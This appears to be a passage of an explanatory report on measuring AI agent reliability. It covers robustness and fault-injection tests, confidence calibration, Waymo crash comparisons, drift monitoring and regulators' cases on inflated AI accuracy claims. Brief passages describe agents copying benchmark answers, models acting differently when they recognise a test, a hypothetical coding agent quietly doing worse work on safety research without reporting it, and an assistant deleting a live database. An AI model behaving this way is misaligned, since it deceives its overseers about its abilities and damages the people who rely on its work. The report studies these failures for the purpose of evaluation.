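Rabanser and colleagues calculate robustness to each kind of change as accuracy with the change divided by accuracy without it, capped at 1. An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 72% scores 0.90.

The paraphrases imitated hurried users, with typos, abbreviations and incomplete sentences. Scores for these paraphrases on the tracker range from 0.76 to 0.96. Most of the best models handled them well on τ-bench, but several did much worse on GAIA. The researchers think this is because an airline agent has few possible actions, so it is likely to choose the right one even if it slightly misunderstands the request. On an open-ended question, an agent with the same misunderstanding can run a completely different web search.

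Changes to the environment did less harm, and most models scored close to 1. The researchers switched times from the 24-hour to the 12-hour clock, for example, and renamed the fields in a tool's replies. They didn't test larger changes, such as a redesigned database or a new version of a tool's interface.

Dividing a model's accuracy with the changes by its accuracy without them can make a weak model look good. On the tracker, an agent with 27.9% accuracy has a robustness of 0.95, while the top-ranked agent, with 74.6% accuracy, has 0.94. With the changes, the weak agent would solve roughly 27% of tasks and the top-ranked agent about 70%. The weak agent may also solve only the easiest tasks, where a misunderstanding is less likely to cause failure.

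Subtracting the two accuracies can make weak models look even more robust, because they have fewer successes to lose. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) therefore also uses a relative measure. On Toolathlon, a benchmark of office tasks using several software tools, the paper's changes reduced GPT-5.6-Sol's score from 34.0 to 29.7 and Qwen3.8-Max's from 12.0 to 7.1. Both models lost between 4 and 5 points, but this was 13% of GPT-5.6-Sol's successes and 41% of Qwen3.8-Max's. Developers should report both accuracies so that buyers can calculate the difference and the ratio.

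Xu and colleagues tested ten models, including Claude Opus 5, on 25 tasks from Toolathlon and 25 from APEX-Agents, a benchmark of work in banking, consulting and law. They changed the user's request, the written procedures, the earlier context or the tool descriptions by removing something necessary, adding something irrelevant or making something false. On average, the models lost 26% of their score on Toolathlon and 22% on APEX-Agents.

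More capable models tended to lose less performance, but the link was too weak to rely on. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash have almost the same general capability, yet on APEX-Agents V4-Pro lost 4% and V4-Flash lost 47%. The most harmful changes differed between the benchmarks. On Toolathlon, removing information from the user's request did by far the most damage, even though the agent could have asked for it. On APEX-Agents, wrong procedures and irrelevant material were among the most damaging.

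With only 25 unchanged tasks, small differences in these losses are weak evidence that one model is more robust than another. Kimi-K3 looks the most robust on APEX-Agents because its score fell only from 40 to 39. If it had solved one more of the unchanged tasks, its score on them would have been 44 and its loss 11% instead of 2.5%.

### Injecting faults

Engineers also deliberately break parts of a system to see whether the rest keeps working, a technique called fault injection. One version is known as chaos engineering. *ReliabilityBench* (2026), a set of stress tests for agents, traces it to Netflix, which caused failures in its own live systems.

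Rabanser and colleagues injected a fault into each tool call with a probability of 0.2. Most models scored close to 1, which suggests they coped very well, but the test was milder than the fault rate implies. In the researchers' published code, the software around the agent retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of success. The fault reaches the agent only if all three retries fail, which has a probability of 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.105. Only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.105) therefore end in a lasting fault, and in a task with ten calls, the agent has about a 19% chance of meeting one.

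The type of fault also matters. Nine in ten of the injected faults are explicit errors, such as a timeout or a refused connection, so the agent can tell that something went wrong. The rest return incomplete, unreadable or empty data, and none of the faults returns a believable but false answer.

Other tests suggest that agents cope much worse with bad data than with explicit errors. *AgentCheck* (2026) tested five agent set-ups ten times each on every type of fault. The set-ups passed about 92% of the tests with faults in running a tool and 48% of those with poor data. In *ToolRobustBench* (2026), seven models succeeded on an average of 98% of undisturbed tool calls, but their robustness scores were only 0.66 to 0.77. Corrupted or incomplete tool output did the most harm to every model, and changes to the tool's interface did the least on average.

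Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they studied one model, Hunyuan-3-High, more closely. Making a tool's description false reduced success about four times as much as adding or removing a tool. The tool still ran without error, so nothing alerted the model. They also examined 30 failures by another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and found that it rarely questioned the altered information and often passed it on without checking.

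The phone company should therefore test the assistant when the billing software returns last month's balance, as well as when it returns nothing. If the company tests only obvious errors, an assistant that pays wrong refunds whenever its data are out of date could still get a high robustness score.

Success rates can also hide how much extra work a model does to recover. When Hunyuan-3-High succeeded despite a change, it used 73% more tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) on average. A few very long runs caused the increase, and the median hardly moved. In a service with a time limit or fixed budget, some of those successes would count as failures.

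### From stress tests to failure rates

In accelerated testing, reliability engineers make failures happen sooner than they would in normal use, for example by running an electronic part at a high temperature. Pan and colleagues describe three versions for AI: running more tasks in the same time, supplying harder or corrupted inputs, and creating difficult surroundings such as bad weather or broken tools.

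In one laboratory test, researchers attacked a small image classifier with noise of several strengths and counted its mistakes as they retrained it. Accuracy fell and then recovered during retraining. Such a test shows how performance changes with stress and repair, which a single score can't show.

Running more tasks of the same kind can support a claim about the ordinary failure rate. Harder inputs and broken tools change the tasks, so developers can't apply the resulting failure rate directly to normal use. Engineers often know how heat speeds up wear in electronic parts, so they can use results from hot tests to estimate wear at normal temperatures. Nobody has a comparable law for how rewording or a false document affects a language model.

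Developers can still use a stress test to estimate failures in real use if they know how often the stress occurs. Suppose the phone company's developer puts one stale record into each of 1,000 test tasks, and 120 tasks fail that would otherwise have succeeded. If the company knows from its records that 1 in 200 real tasks involves a stale record, this fault adds about 0.12 × 0.005 = 0.0006 failures per task, or 0.6 per 1,000 tasks. The calculation assumes that the injected records resemble real ones and that several faults rarely occur together. If wrong refunds count as severe failures, this fault alone could account for more than half of the 1 in 1,000 that the contract allows.

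Pan and colleagues also want stress tests to check whether the system detects a problem, contains it and recovers. The phone company could use the same 1,000 tasks to measure how often the assistant noticed the stale record and how often a refund limit stopped the payment.

### Stated confidence

An agent that sometimes fails is easier to use if its stated confidence helps users decide when to check its work. Rabanser and colleagues measure this in three ways. For calibration, they group tasks by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the success rate in each group, average the gaps weighted by group size, and subtract the result from 1. For discrimination, they calculate how often the success had the higher confidence across all pairs of one success and one failure. Ties count as half, according to Princeton's *Methodology* page. The third measure, the Brier score,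 is 1 minus the average of (confidence − result)², where the result is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

Suppose two agents each complete seven of ten tasks. The first reports 70% confidence on every task. The second reports 95% on the seven it completed and 30% on the three it failed.

| | Always 70% | 95% or 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Discrimination | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Brier score | 0.79 | 0.97 |

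The first agent is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a manager decide which tasks to check. A manager could catch all three of the second agent's failures by checking every task where its confidence is below 50%. A developer who reports only calibration can therefore make an agent's confidence look more useful than it is.

Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench, but on GAIA it has stagnated or got worse. Even on τ-bench, most models did no better on the tasks they were most confident about than on tasks chosen at random, though Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did somewhat better. On the tracker, the most accurate agent solves 80% of tasks but has a discrimination score of 0.54, barely above chance.

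The agents gave their confidence after they had finished. Rabanser and colleagues chose this method because customers can use it without access to a model's internal activity. Confidence given at the end can help a person decide which reports to reread, but it comes too late to stop a refund or a deletion. To support a claim that an agent asks for help when it is unsure, a developer would have to ask the agent for its confidence before each irreversible action.

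### Broken rules

The safety score combines how often an agent breaks a rule with how serious the violations are. The researchers give each violation a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, and use the most serious one in each task. The safety score is

1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average weight in those tasks).

The newest leading models broke far fewer rules on τ-bench than older ones. The most common violations were wrong charges and refunds, and serious violations were rare.

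Two agents can still get the same score when one's violations are much more serious. An agent that commits a minor violation in 8% of tasks scores 1 − 0.08 × 0.25 = 0.98, and so does one that commits a very serious violation in 2% of tasks. The phone company could correct the minor violations by hand, but it couldn't recover private data that the second agent had already sent to a stranger. A buyer should ask for the number of violations at each level of severity.

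### Objections and replies

Rabanser and colleagues accept that their two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do. They also ran each benchmark with only one scaffold (the software around the model), and other scaffolds could give quite different results. They plan to add Claude Code and Codex, two widely used coding agents. Given these limits, their results can show that accuracy and reliability sometimes diverge, but a buyer can't use them to determine how reliable a model will be inside the buyer's own product.

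GPT-4o may not be a reliable safety judge. The researchers acknowledge this and want people to check the safety scores. Until then, the low violation rates depend partly on which violations GPT-4o noticed.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that high capability makes separate reliability tests unnecessary only if a model is always right. Today's agents are far from that on realistic tasks, and researchers keep making the tasks harder.

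The objection is stronger for consistency than this reply suggests. If an agent's accuracy is *a*, its outcome consistency can't be lower than (2*a* − 1)². This minimum is 0.04 at an accuracy of 60%, 0.64 at 90% and 0.96 at 99%. Better models therefore become more consistent on the tested tasks, and the results for GPT-6.2 Astra fit this pattern.

High accuracy does not guarantee robustness or safety. An agent that is 99% accurate under normal conditions can still fail whenever its data are out of date, and its remaining failures can all be serious. The two DeepSeek models show how much robustness can differ between models of similar capability. Developers may eventually need fewer repeated runs of easy tasks, but they will still need to test under changed conditions and count severe failures.

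Some users also don't want consistency, such as those using a tool to generate ideas, which should give different answers each time. Rabanser and colleagues reply that users can change the weight of each measure or leave it out. This is reasonable, but a developer who advertises one overall score has chosen the weights for the customer.

The researchers also acknowledge that their scores are not failure rates. Calculating failure rates would require an agreed definition of failure and knowledge of how often each kind of task occurs. An overall score of 0.87 can help a buyer compare agents tested in the same way, but it doesn't mean that 87% of tasks succeed or that an agent will work for a month without failing.

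### Why results may not carry over to use

Errors in a test can make its results wrong. Almost half of τ-bench's original airline tasks had errors, such as incorrect answers or unclear instructions. When Rabanser and colleagues removed the faulty tasks, accuracy rose for nearly all agents and calibration improved noticeably, but consistency and robustness didn't reliably improve. In a comment to NIST, researchers at Princeton University warned that such errors can distort reliability measures more than accuracy.

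Suppose that an agent is right 90% of the time and reports 90% confidence. If the answer key marks every answer wrong on a fifth of the tasks, the agent's measured accuracy falls to 72%. It then seems overconfident by 18 points, although its confidence is correct. A developer who retrained it to report lower confidence would make the product worse.

Agents can also find a benchmark's answers instead of working them out. In early versions of the GAIA test, the agents had access to a folder containing the answer to each question, and many went to websites that had copied the benchmark. The Princeton University researchers blocked access to both before they published the final results. Copying can raise consistency as well as accuracy, because a copied answer is the same every time.

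The file paths in the same test included the name GAIA, which could have revealed to an agent that it was being tested. Models can notice such hints. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, from November 2026, reports that the model showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated. A model that recognises a test may follow rules more carefully than it would in normal use. It may also be less careful if it believes nothing around it is real, as in Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents. Developers can remove obvious hints and build tests from real requests, but it is hard to show that no hint remains.

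Performance could also depend on the reason the user gives for a task. For example, a coding agent might complete 80% of tasks described as product development but only 60% of matched tasks described as safety research, and not report that it did worse work.

Paraphrasing the requests wouldn't reveal this problem, because it keeps their meaning the same. A developer who claims that an agent works equally well for all its customers should also vary who is asking and what the work is for, and check the quality of the work instead of relying on the agent to report problems.

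## Evidence from systems in use

Once a product is in use, its developer can see what customers ask of it and how it performs as real databases go out of date. The records cover months instead of the hours of a test run, so they can include some failures that take months to appear, such as those of an assistant whose memory slowly fills with old account details.

### From counts to rates

To turn a list of failures into a failure rate, a developer needs a written definition of failure in advance, so that staff don't decide case by case what to count. The developer also needs to record how much the system was used, known as its exposure, and which version was running at the time. Without the exposure, someone comparing two systems can misjudge which one fails more often. For example, if a phone company runs one assistant on its website and another in its app, the website assistant may have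 more recorded failures but a lower failure rate, because customers use it more.

| | Website assistant | App assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Severe failures last month | 40 | 15 |
| Requests last month | 200,000 | 20,000 |
| Severe failures per 1,000 requests | 0.20 | 0.75 |

The app assistant has fewer failures in total than the website assistant, but its failure rate is almost four times as high. If the company moved it to the website because of its lower total, it could expect about 150 severe failures a month there instead of 40.

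### Disengagements in California

The same reversal occurs in the records of driverless cars on California's public roads. Pan and colleagues analysed two years of records containing 479 disengagements, or exits from autonomous mode. Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest disengagement rate.

| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Monthly change in rate | 95% interval for the change |
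|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2.1% | −5.1% to +1.0% |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7.0% | −9.1% to −4.7% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −13.6% | −20.4% to −6.2% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +0.8% | −3.6% to +5.5% |

In the model, each company's expected count for a month is its miles multiplied by a rate that changes by the same percentage every month. The slope is the natural logarithm of the ratio of one month's rate to the previous month's. Waymo's slope was −0.021, which means its rate fell by about 2% a month. Over the two years, that would add up to a fall of almost 40%.

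Whether this was a real improvement depends on how much monthly counts vary by chance. If disengagements occur independently, the counts follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its average. Waymo had about nine disengagements a month, so a typical month should differ from the trend by about three. On that assumption, the slope has a standard error of 0.011 and is 1.9 standard errors from zero, which is weak evidence of improvement.

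The variance of Waymo's counts was 2.03 times what the Poisson distribution predicts, so Pan and colleagues multiplied the standard error by √2.03, which raised it to 0.016. The slope is then only 1.3 standard errors from zero. Even if Waymo's rate had never changed, chance would produce a trend this steep, up or down, about one time in five. Pan and colleagues conclude that Waymo should have kept monitoring instead of reporting progress. Cruise and Pony AI still show a clear improvement after the same correction. Zoox drove too few miles for its flat trend to mean much.

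The correction allows for the extra variability but doesn't explain it. Disengagements may have clustered in certain months, or the companies may have changed their cars or routes. The disengagement rate can therefore fall without the driving getting better. A company could also lower its rate by telling its safety drivers to wait longer before taking over, which might make testing more dangerous. Once a company removes the safety driver, nobody in the car can take over, so researchers have to count crashes instead.

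### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo publishes the largest such count. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares the number of crashes its cars had with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, counting all crashes regardless of fault.

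| Outcome | Waymo's crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The counts are calculated from Waymo's published rates and reductions. The intervals are calculated with the exact Poisson method, which Waymo uses for its crash rates, and don't include uncertainty in the human rate.

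The reduction differs by type of crash. At intersections, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles where human drivers would have had about 404. They had 7 with pedestrians instead of 93, and 9 with cyclists instead of 65. Rear-end crashes were reduced by only 48%, with 88 instead of 169, and make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes.

The human figures come from police records and official mileage estimates for the counties where Waymo operates. They leave out freeways, and Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. About 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The intervals don't include uncertainty about the adjustment, which Waymo says is hard to calculate and may differ between cities.

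### An independent count

Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US organisation funded by car insurers, handled the reporting problem differently. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with 1,692 crash reports that driverless-car companies had filed with the federal government between July 2021 and December 2024. They removed duplicates, which left 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents that weren't real crashes, weren't on public roads, involved manual driving or lacked a usable description, which left 736.

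The researchers then read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22% of the descriptions. These judgements are subjective, but the reports mention police involvement in 68% of the "yes" cases and 16% of the "no" cases.

Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes over about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% interval 60% to 75%), and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. In Austin, its overall rate was slightly higher than that of human drivers, but it had driven very little there.

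In San Francisco, the estimated reduction in injury crashes depends heavily on the human benchmark. Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Teoh and colleagues counted only crashes in police records and covered the whole urban area, whereas Waymo added unreported crashes and gave more weight to the busy districts it serves. The rate for Waymo's cars was 0.67, about 90% below Waymo's benchmark and 47% below the lower one, though the second comparison is probably unfair to Waymo.

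The same calculation is not possible for the other companies because they have to report crashes but not miles, as IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains, and only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types, which does not require mileage. But if side-on collisions make up a larger share of one company's crashes, that company may have more of them or just fewer crashes of other kinds.

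### Objections and replies

Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, collected objections from several researchers, including that Waymo controls the information and its employees wrote most of the analyses. A reply in the magazine The Argument, *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*, pointed out that anyone can download the crash data and repeat the work. The IIHS has since done its own analysis, although it relied on Waymo's figures for the miles driven.

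Henry Liu of the University of Michigan objected that Waymo has mostly driven on streets with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or less. Both comparisons exclude freeways, which partly answers his objection. But nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. Nobody has the mileage for each speed limit, so the researchers couldn't correct for the difference. The results also don't show how Waymo performs in snow, which is rare in the cities it serves.

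*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) points out that the human average also includes drunk drivers and old cars without modern safety technology. Old cars seem to explain little of the gap. In a study that Waymo cites, carried out with the insurer Swiss Re, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of newer cars. Waymo has no comparable figure for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles they drive. Its comparison can therefore show that replacing average driving with Waymo's would reduce crashes, but not that its cars drive as well as a careful person.

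Many of Waymo's cars are also empty, so there are fewer people to hurt. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 cars had nobody inside. This probably accounts for some of the reduction in injuries, but airbags deploy in empty cars too, and airbag crashes fell by about as much as injury crashes did.

The death rate is the hardest to assess. After 127 million miles, Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes but were not directly responsible for either. Zipper quoted a Berkeley researcher who divided the miles by the deaths and got a higher death rate than the US average of one per 80 million miles.

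That calculation mixes two units. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each car has had one crash in 100 miles. The Argument calculates that a human-driven vehicle is involved in a fatal crash about once every 56 million miles. Waymo's figure was then about 64 million, which looks slightly better, but a third crash would have made it worse than the human figure.

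Waymo agrees that it hasn't driven enough miles to draw a conclusion about deaths, as RAND's mileage calculation would suggest. Phil Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University estimates that it will need to drive about 2 billion miles to do so. The Argument calls it a safe bet that deaths will fall along with serious injuries. That seems likely, but a machine's rare failures can differ from a person's. In 2023, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian 20 feet after another car knocked them into its path.

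### When the system changes

Koopman also wants companies to "reset the odometer" after major software updates, because an update could make the cars much more dangerous. Waymo replies that it tests every major update before release, and that dividing the miles among versions would leave too few in each for firm conclusions. Its published totals combine all versions, although it drove more than half of the miles after September 2025.

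A bad update can be hard to detect in combined totals. Waymo has recently added about 16 million miles a month, and at its usual rate it would have about 11 injury crashes over that distance. If a faulty update doubled the number of crashes for one month, the overall rate would rise only from 0.67 to 0.71 per million miles, but the monthly count would rise from 11 to 22, which is much easier to notice. Developers should therefore publish results by month and version as well as in total.

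Customers often don't know when a provider changes the version of a language model they use. Most send requests to an endpoint, an internet address where the provider runs the model. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) point out in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* that an endpoint can stay fast and available while the provider changes the model's weights, the software that runs it or the hardware. Providers may also switch to a quantized version, which stores the weights less precisely to save money.

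*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) measured how often such changes happen. The researchers sent hourly requests to 189 endpoints from 10 providers for more than four months. They asked for a single token each time and recorded the probabilities the model gave to possible tokens, which shift even after small changes to the model. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 of the endpoints, about 15%. If they tracked every endpoint for the full period, that is roughly one change per endpoint every 20 months.

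Of the 37 changes, 34 affected models whose weights anyone can download. Providers can run the same published weights in different ways, so these models can be less stable than a customer might expect. The providers Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, but Nebius AI said it makes changes regularly.

The method works only where the provider reveals the probabilities, and many don't. Leshin and colleagues use a monitor that needs only the answers. It regularly sends the same prompts, samples several answers to each, and measures how much the new answers differ from the old ones. It then shuffles old and new answers together many times to see how often chance alone produces a difference that large. The researchers found that the same model could be much more stable with one provider than with another.

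*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents a way to detect changes in a model behind an API at about a thirtieth of the cost of alternatives. The method uses prompts for which even a tiny change to the model noticeably alters the answers. The researchers tried it on 131 endpoints from 34 providers.

A detected change may make the product better, worse or neither. The customer has to repeat its tests to find out, just as it would after making its own change to a prompt or tool.

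### Monitoring for drift

Ordinary software monitoring counts crashes, timeouts and error messages. It can miss a decline in the quality of a language model's answers, because the model still returns them promptly and without an error. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) gives an example from March 2023, when developers using GPT-4 noticed that it followed instructions differently and wrote code in a different style. OpenAI had announced no update, and no monitoring alarm had gone off.

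Drift monitoring checks for changes in what the system receives and produces. One method turns each request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compares this week's requests with those from the test period. Another sends the same set of requests repeatedly and compares the answers over time. A third tracks results, such as how often staff overrule the system or auditors find a mistake. Each method can miss changes that another would detect.

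| What changes | Comparing requests | Repeating fixed requests | Auditing live conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers ask about a new tariff | Detects it | Misses it | Detects any resulting failures |
| The provider alters the model | Misses it | Usually detects it | Detects any resulting failures |
| The refund period falls from 30 days to 14 | Misses it | Misses it until someone updates the correct answers | Detects it if the auditors know the new rule |

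Audits cover the most, but they can be slow to reveal a rise in failures. The phone company's auditors check 5,000 conversations a month, so at the contract's limit of 1 severe failure in 1,000 they would find five on average. If the company raised an alarm whenever they found ten or more in a month, a false alarm would occur about once every two and a half years. But if the failure rate doubled, each month's audit would have only a 54% chance of triggering the alarm, which would take almost two months on average. A lower threshold would shorten the delay but cause more false alarms.

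Two months is far too long for an agent that can move money, so such an agent also needs a separate check on each action. Pan and colleagues want the response to depend on the risk. The checking program might log an unusual search, prompt a person to confirm a large refund, and cut the agent off if it tries to obtain someone else's password.

### Failure reporting and reliability growth

Finding failures improves a product only if someone acts on them. Reliability engineers use a loop called a failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system. Staff record each failure with its severity, the product version and the circumstances. Engineers look for the cause, make a repair, and compare the failure rate before and after the repair. They use the term reliability growth for a failure rate that keeps falling over successive repairs.

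Repairing an AI product can mean retraining the model, rewriting its instructions, narrowing its permissions or correcting a document. Each repair creates a new version. The comparison between the old and new versions has to cover every kind of failure, because a change that stops an assistant from issuing wrong refunds might also make it refuse correct ones.

Suppose the assistant pays 20 wrong refunds in 100,000 requests. The developer makes it check the balance again before paying, and the assistant then pays 10 wrong refunds in the next 100,000 requests. The rate has halved, but if the repair had done nothing, chance would produce a difference this large about one time in ten. The developer should also be wary of comparing the results with an unusually bad month, since the next month would probably have been better anyway.

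In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because its cars had repeatedly driven past stopped school buses. Missy Cummings of George Mason University suggested that a flawed update might have caused the problem. Waymo neither confirmed nor denied this when Zipper asked. Crash statistics could have missed this dangerous behaviour, because a car can illegally pass a school bus many times without hitting anyone.

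Pan and colleagues apply the same loop to systems that modify themselves. They would treat each change a system keeps as a repair, with its own version number, independent tests and a comparison of failures before and after. Otherwise a system could raise its score on a task while losing another ability, and nobody would know which change was responsible.

### Field failure rates of language-model agents

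Nobody has published failure rates for language-model agents in ordinary use that are comparable to Waymo's crash rates. Pan and colleagues describe controlled tests with simulated tasks and deliberate faults, but they do not describe any public field records that link each failure to the amount of use, version, tools and memory settings. Developers and large customers may have such records but have little reason to publish them.

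Public incident databases can't show how often a system fails, because they collect only events that somebody noticed and reported, usually without recording how much the system was used. Ten listed incidents could mean 1 failure in 1,000 tasks if customers ran 10,000 tasks, or 1 in 10 million if they ran 100 million. If people report only one failure in a hundred, the true rate is a hundred times higher in both cases. A popular agent also tends to have more listed incidents than an obscure one that fails more often.

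*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divides driverless-car incidents from a public database by a separate measure of exposure, the miles that companies had reported in California. The result is 1.67 incidents per million miles, close to the paper's figure of about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles for human drivers. But the incidents came from several jurisdictions and included near misses and software faults, while the miles came only from California. The researchers advise caution about the comparison.

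Incident reports can help developers find out how agents fail. A developer who reads that Replit's assistant deleted a live database can count such deletions as failures and test whether its own agent can be led to do the same. To learn how often its agent does this, the developer has to log every task and tool call, including uneventful ones, and search them all in the same way. Even a developer with complete logs can miss failures, as Anthropic did when its first search of its cybersecurity tests overlooked an incident. A customer who receives a failure rate should therefore ask how the developer looked for failures as well as how many tasks it counted.

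## Developers' claims that outsiders tested

Buyers rarely see a developer's logs or test records, so they often have to rely on its advertising. In each of the four cases below, outsiders examined a developer's claims. A hallucination here is a false or unsupported statement that an AI system presents as fact.

| Product | Developer's claim | Outsiders' finding |
|---|---|---|
| Workado's AI-text detector | 98.3% accuracy | At best 74.5% accuracy on non-academic text |
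| Pieces Technologies' hospital summaries | Fewer than 1 severe hallucination in 100,000 | Claim "likely inaccurate", but no measured rate |
| Epic's sepsis model | Ranks a patient with sepsis above one without in 76% to 83% of pairs | 63% of pairs |
| Lexis+ AI's legal research | "Hallucination-free linked legal citations" | Hallucinations in 17% of answers |

At least three of these claims had some basis. In each case, the developer took a figure or promise that held for one kind of text, one definition or one narrow measure, and presented it as if it applied to the product in general. Too little is public about Pieces to know whether it did the same.

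### The US rule on advertising claims

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices in the United States. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces it, explained in a 1984 policy statement how it applies to factual claims in advertising. Before publishing a claim, an advertiser needs substantiation, meaning evidence that gives it a "reasonable basis" for the claim. A company that tests its product only after customers complain has broken the rule, even if the product passes.

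How much evidence is reasonable depends on the kind of claim and product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of getting evidence, and what experts in the field would expect. A claim about software that drafts clinical notes therefore needs more support than one about a tool that suggests slogans. An advertiser that writes "tests prove" must have such tests.

The rule covers factual claims that an advertisement states or implies. It doesn't cover boasts that buyers won't take literally, such as "the world's smartest assistant". A developer may therefore run less legal risk with a vague boast than with a precise figure, although only the figure gives buyers something to check.

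### Workado's AI-text detector

Workado, an Arizona company, sold a tool that marks which sentences in a text were probably written by AI. Until June 2024, it advertised an accuracy of 98% or 98.3% on text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard. It also told customers that the detector had been trained on blog posts and Wikipedia entries.

According to the FTC's *Complaint*, students in Norway built the underlying model for an undergraduate thesis about detecting machine-written academic text. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and published it for anyone to use. Workado didn't alter the model or test it on the marketing copy its customers submitted. The company took the 98.3% figure from the students' results on academic text.

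The students had also tested non-academic text and published the results. Their best accuracy on a mixture of human and AI writing was 74.5%, and the model recognised only 53.2% of the AI-written texts. Workado could therefore have found the evidence against its claim in the same place as the figure it advertised.

When the FTC announced the case in April 2025, it described the 53% as the detector's accuracy on general-purpose content, and an official compared the product to a coin toss. In the complaint, however, 53% is the share of AI-written texts the model caught. Neither this figure nor the 74.5% supports the 98% claim. If both come from the same test, and half the texts in it were AI-written, the model recognised about 96% of the human-written ones. A marketer would then get false reassurance about almost half the AI-written copy they checked, but a student who had written their own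 essay would rarely be falsely accused.

Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations. Under the FTC's *Decision and Order* of August 2025, the company may not make claims about how well its detectors work unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" for each one. It also had to email its subscribers about the case. The settlement included no payment, but each future violation can cost up to $53,088.

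Two advocacy groups asked the FTC to make Workado submit its detector for independent testing, but the agency declined because it considered the order sufficient. The FTC's earlier notice, *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), described a duty to post a summary of the evidence online within a day of making a claim. The final order has no such duty, so customers may never see Workado's evidence, although the FTC can inspect it.

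### Pieces Technologies' hospital summaries

Pieces Technologies, a company in Dallas, sells software that summarises hospital patients' conditions and treatment for staff. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the company advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 per 100,000, which is the same number. At least four major Texas hospitals used the software, which had produced more than 5.4 million summaries across all customers.

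The Texas attorney general investigated and announced in September 2024 that the figures were probably inaccurate and might have deceived hospitals. The state didn't publish its own rate, so outsiders can't tell how far the advertised rate was from the true one, or why.

The advertised rate was also ambiguous, because the 100,000 could refer to summaries or to individual statements. In 5.4 million summaries, the first reading would allow up to 54 severe hallucinations, and the second would allow up to 1,080 if each summary has 20 statements. A hospital needs to know which reading is meant, which errors count as severe, and who looked for them. By the 3/n rule, supporting the claim about summaries would require checking about 300,000 of them and finding no severe hallucinations.

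Pieces denied wrongdoing. It told HIPAA Journal that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately and that the rate was the agreement's only subject. Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024) reports Pieces' statement that it had spent several years developing its own system for classifying hallucinations by severity, because the industry had none for hospital summaries. The company also objected that the attorney general's press release raised safety concerns that the agreement doesn't mention.

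The lack of a shared classification is a difficulty, and a developer that builds its own deserves some credit. But without a shared one, hospitals couldn't interpret the advertised rate unless Pieces explained its classification.

Under the settlement, whenever Pieces advertises a metric in the next five years, it must either disclose what the metric means and how it calculated the result, or hire an independent auditor whose findings support the claim, according to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024). A hospital would benefit from both, since an auditor can confirm that a calculation is correct without the hospital learning that "severe" excludes errors it cares about.

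Pieces also agreed to tell customers about known or reasonably foreseeable harms and misuses, and to make no unsubstantiated claims about accuracy or reliability, according to *Novel Settlement Reached in Generative AI Deceptive Trade Practices Healthcare Investigation* (Rangel, 2024). The company paid no penalty and can ask the state to end the agreement after one year.

### Epic's sepsis model

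Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat early. Epic, whose software runs patient records in many US hospitals, offers a model that repeatedly scores each patient's risk of sepsis and can alert staff when the score is high. Epic had reported an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model. Like the discrimination score for agents, the AUC is the share of pairs in which the right case ranks higher. Each pair here has one patient who develops sepsis and one who doesn't, and the first should get the higher score. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

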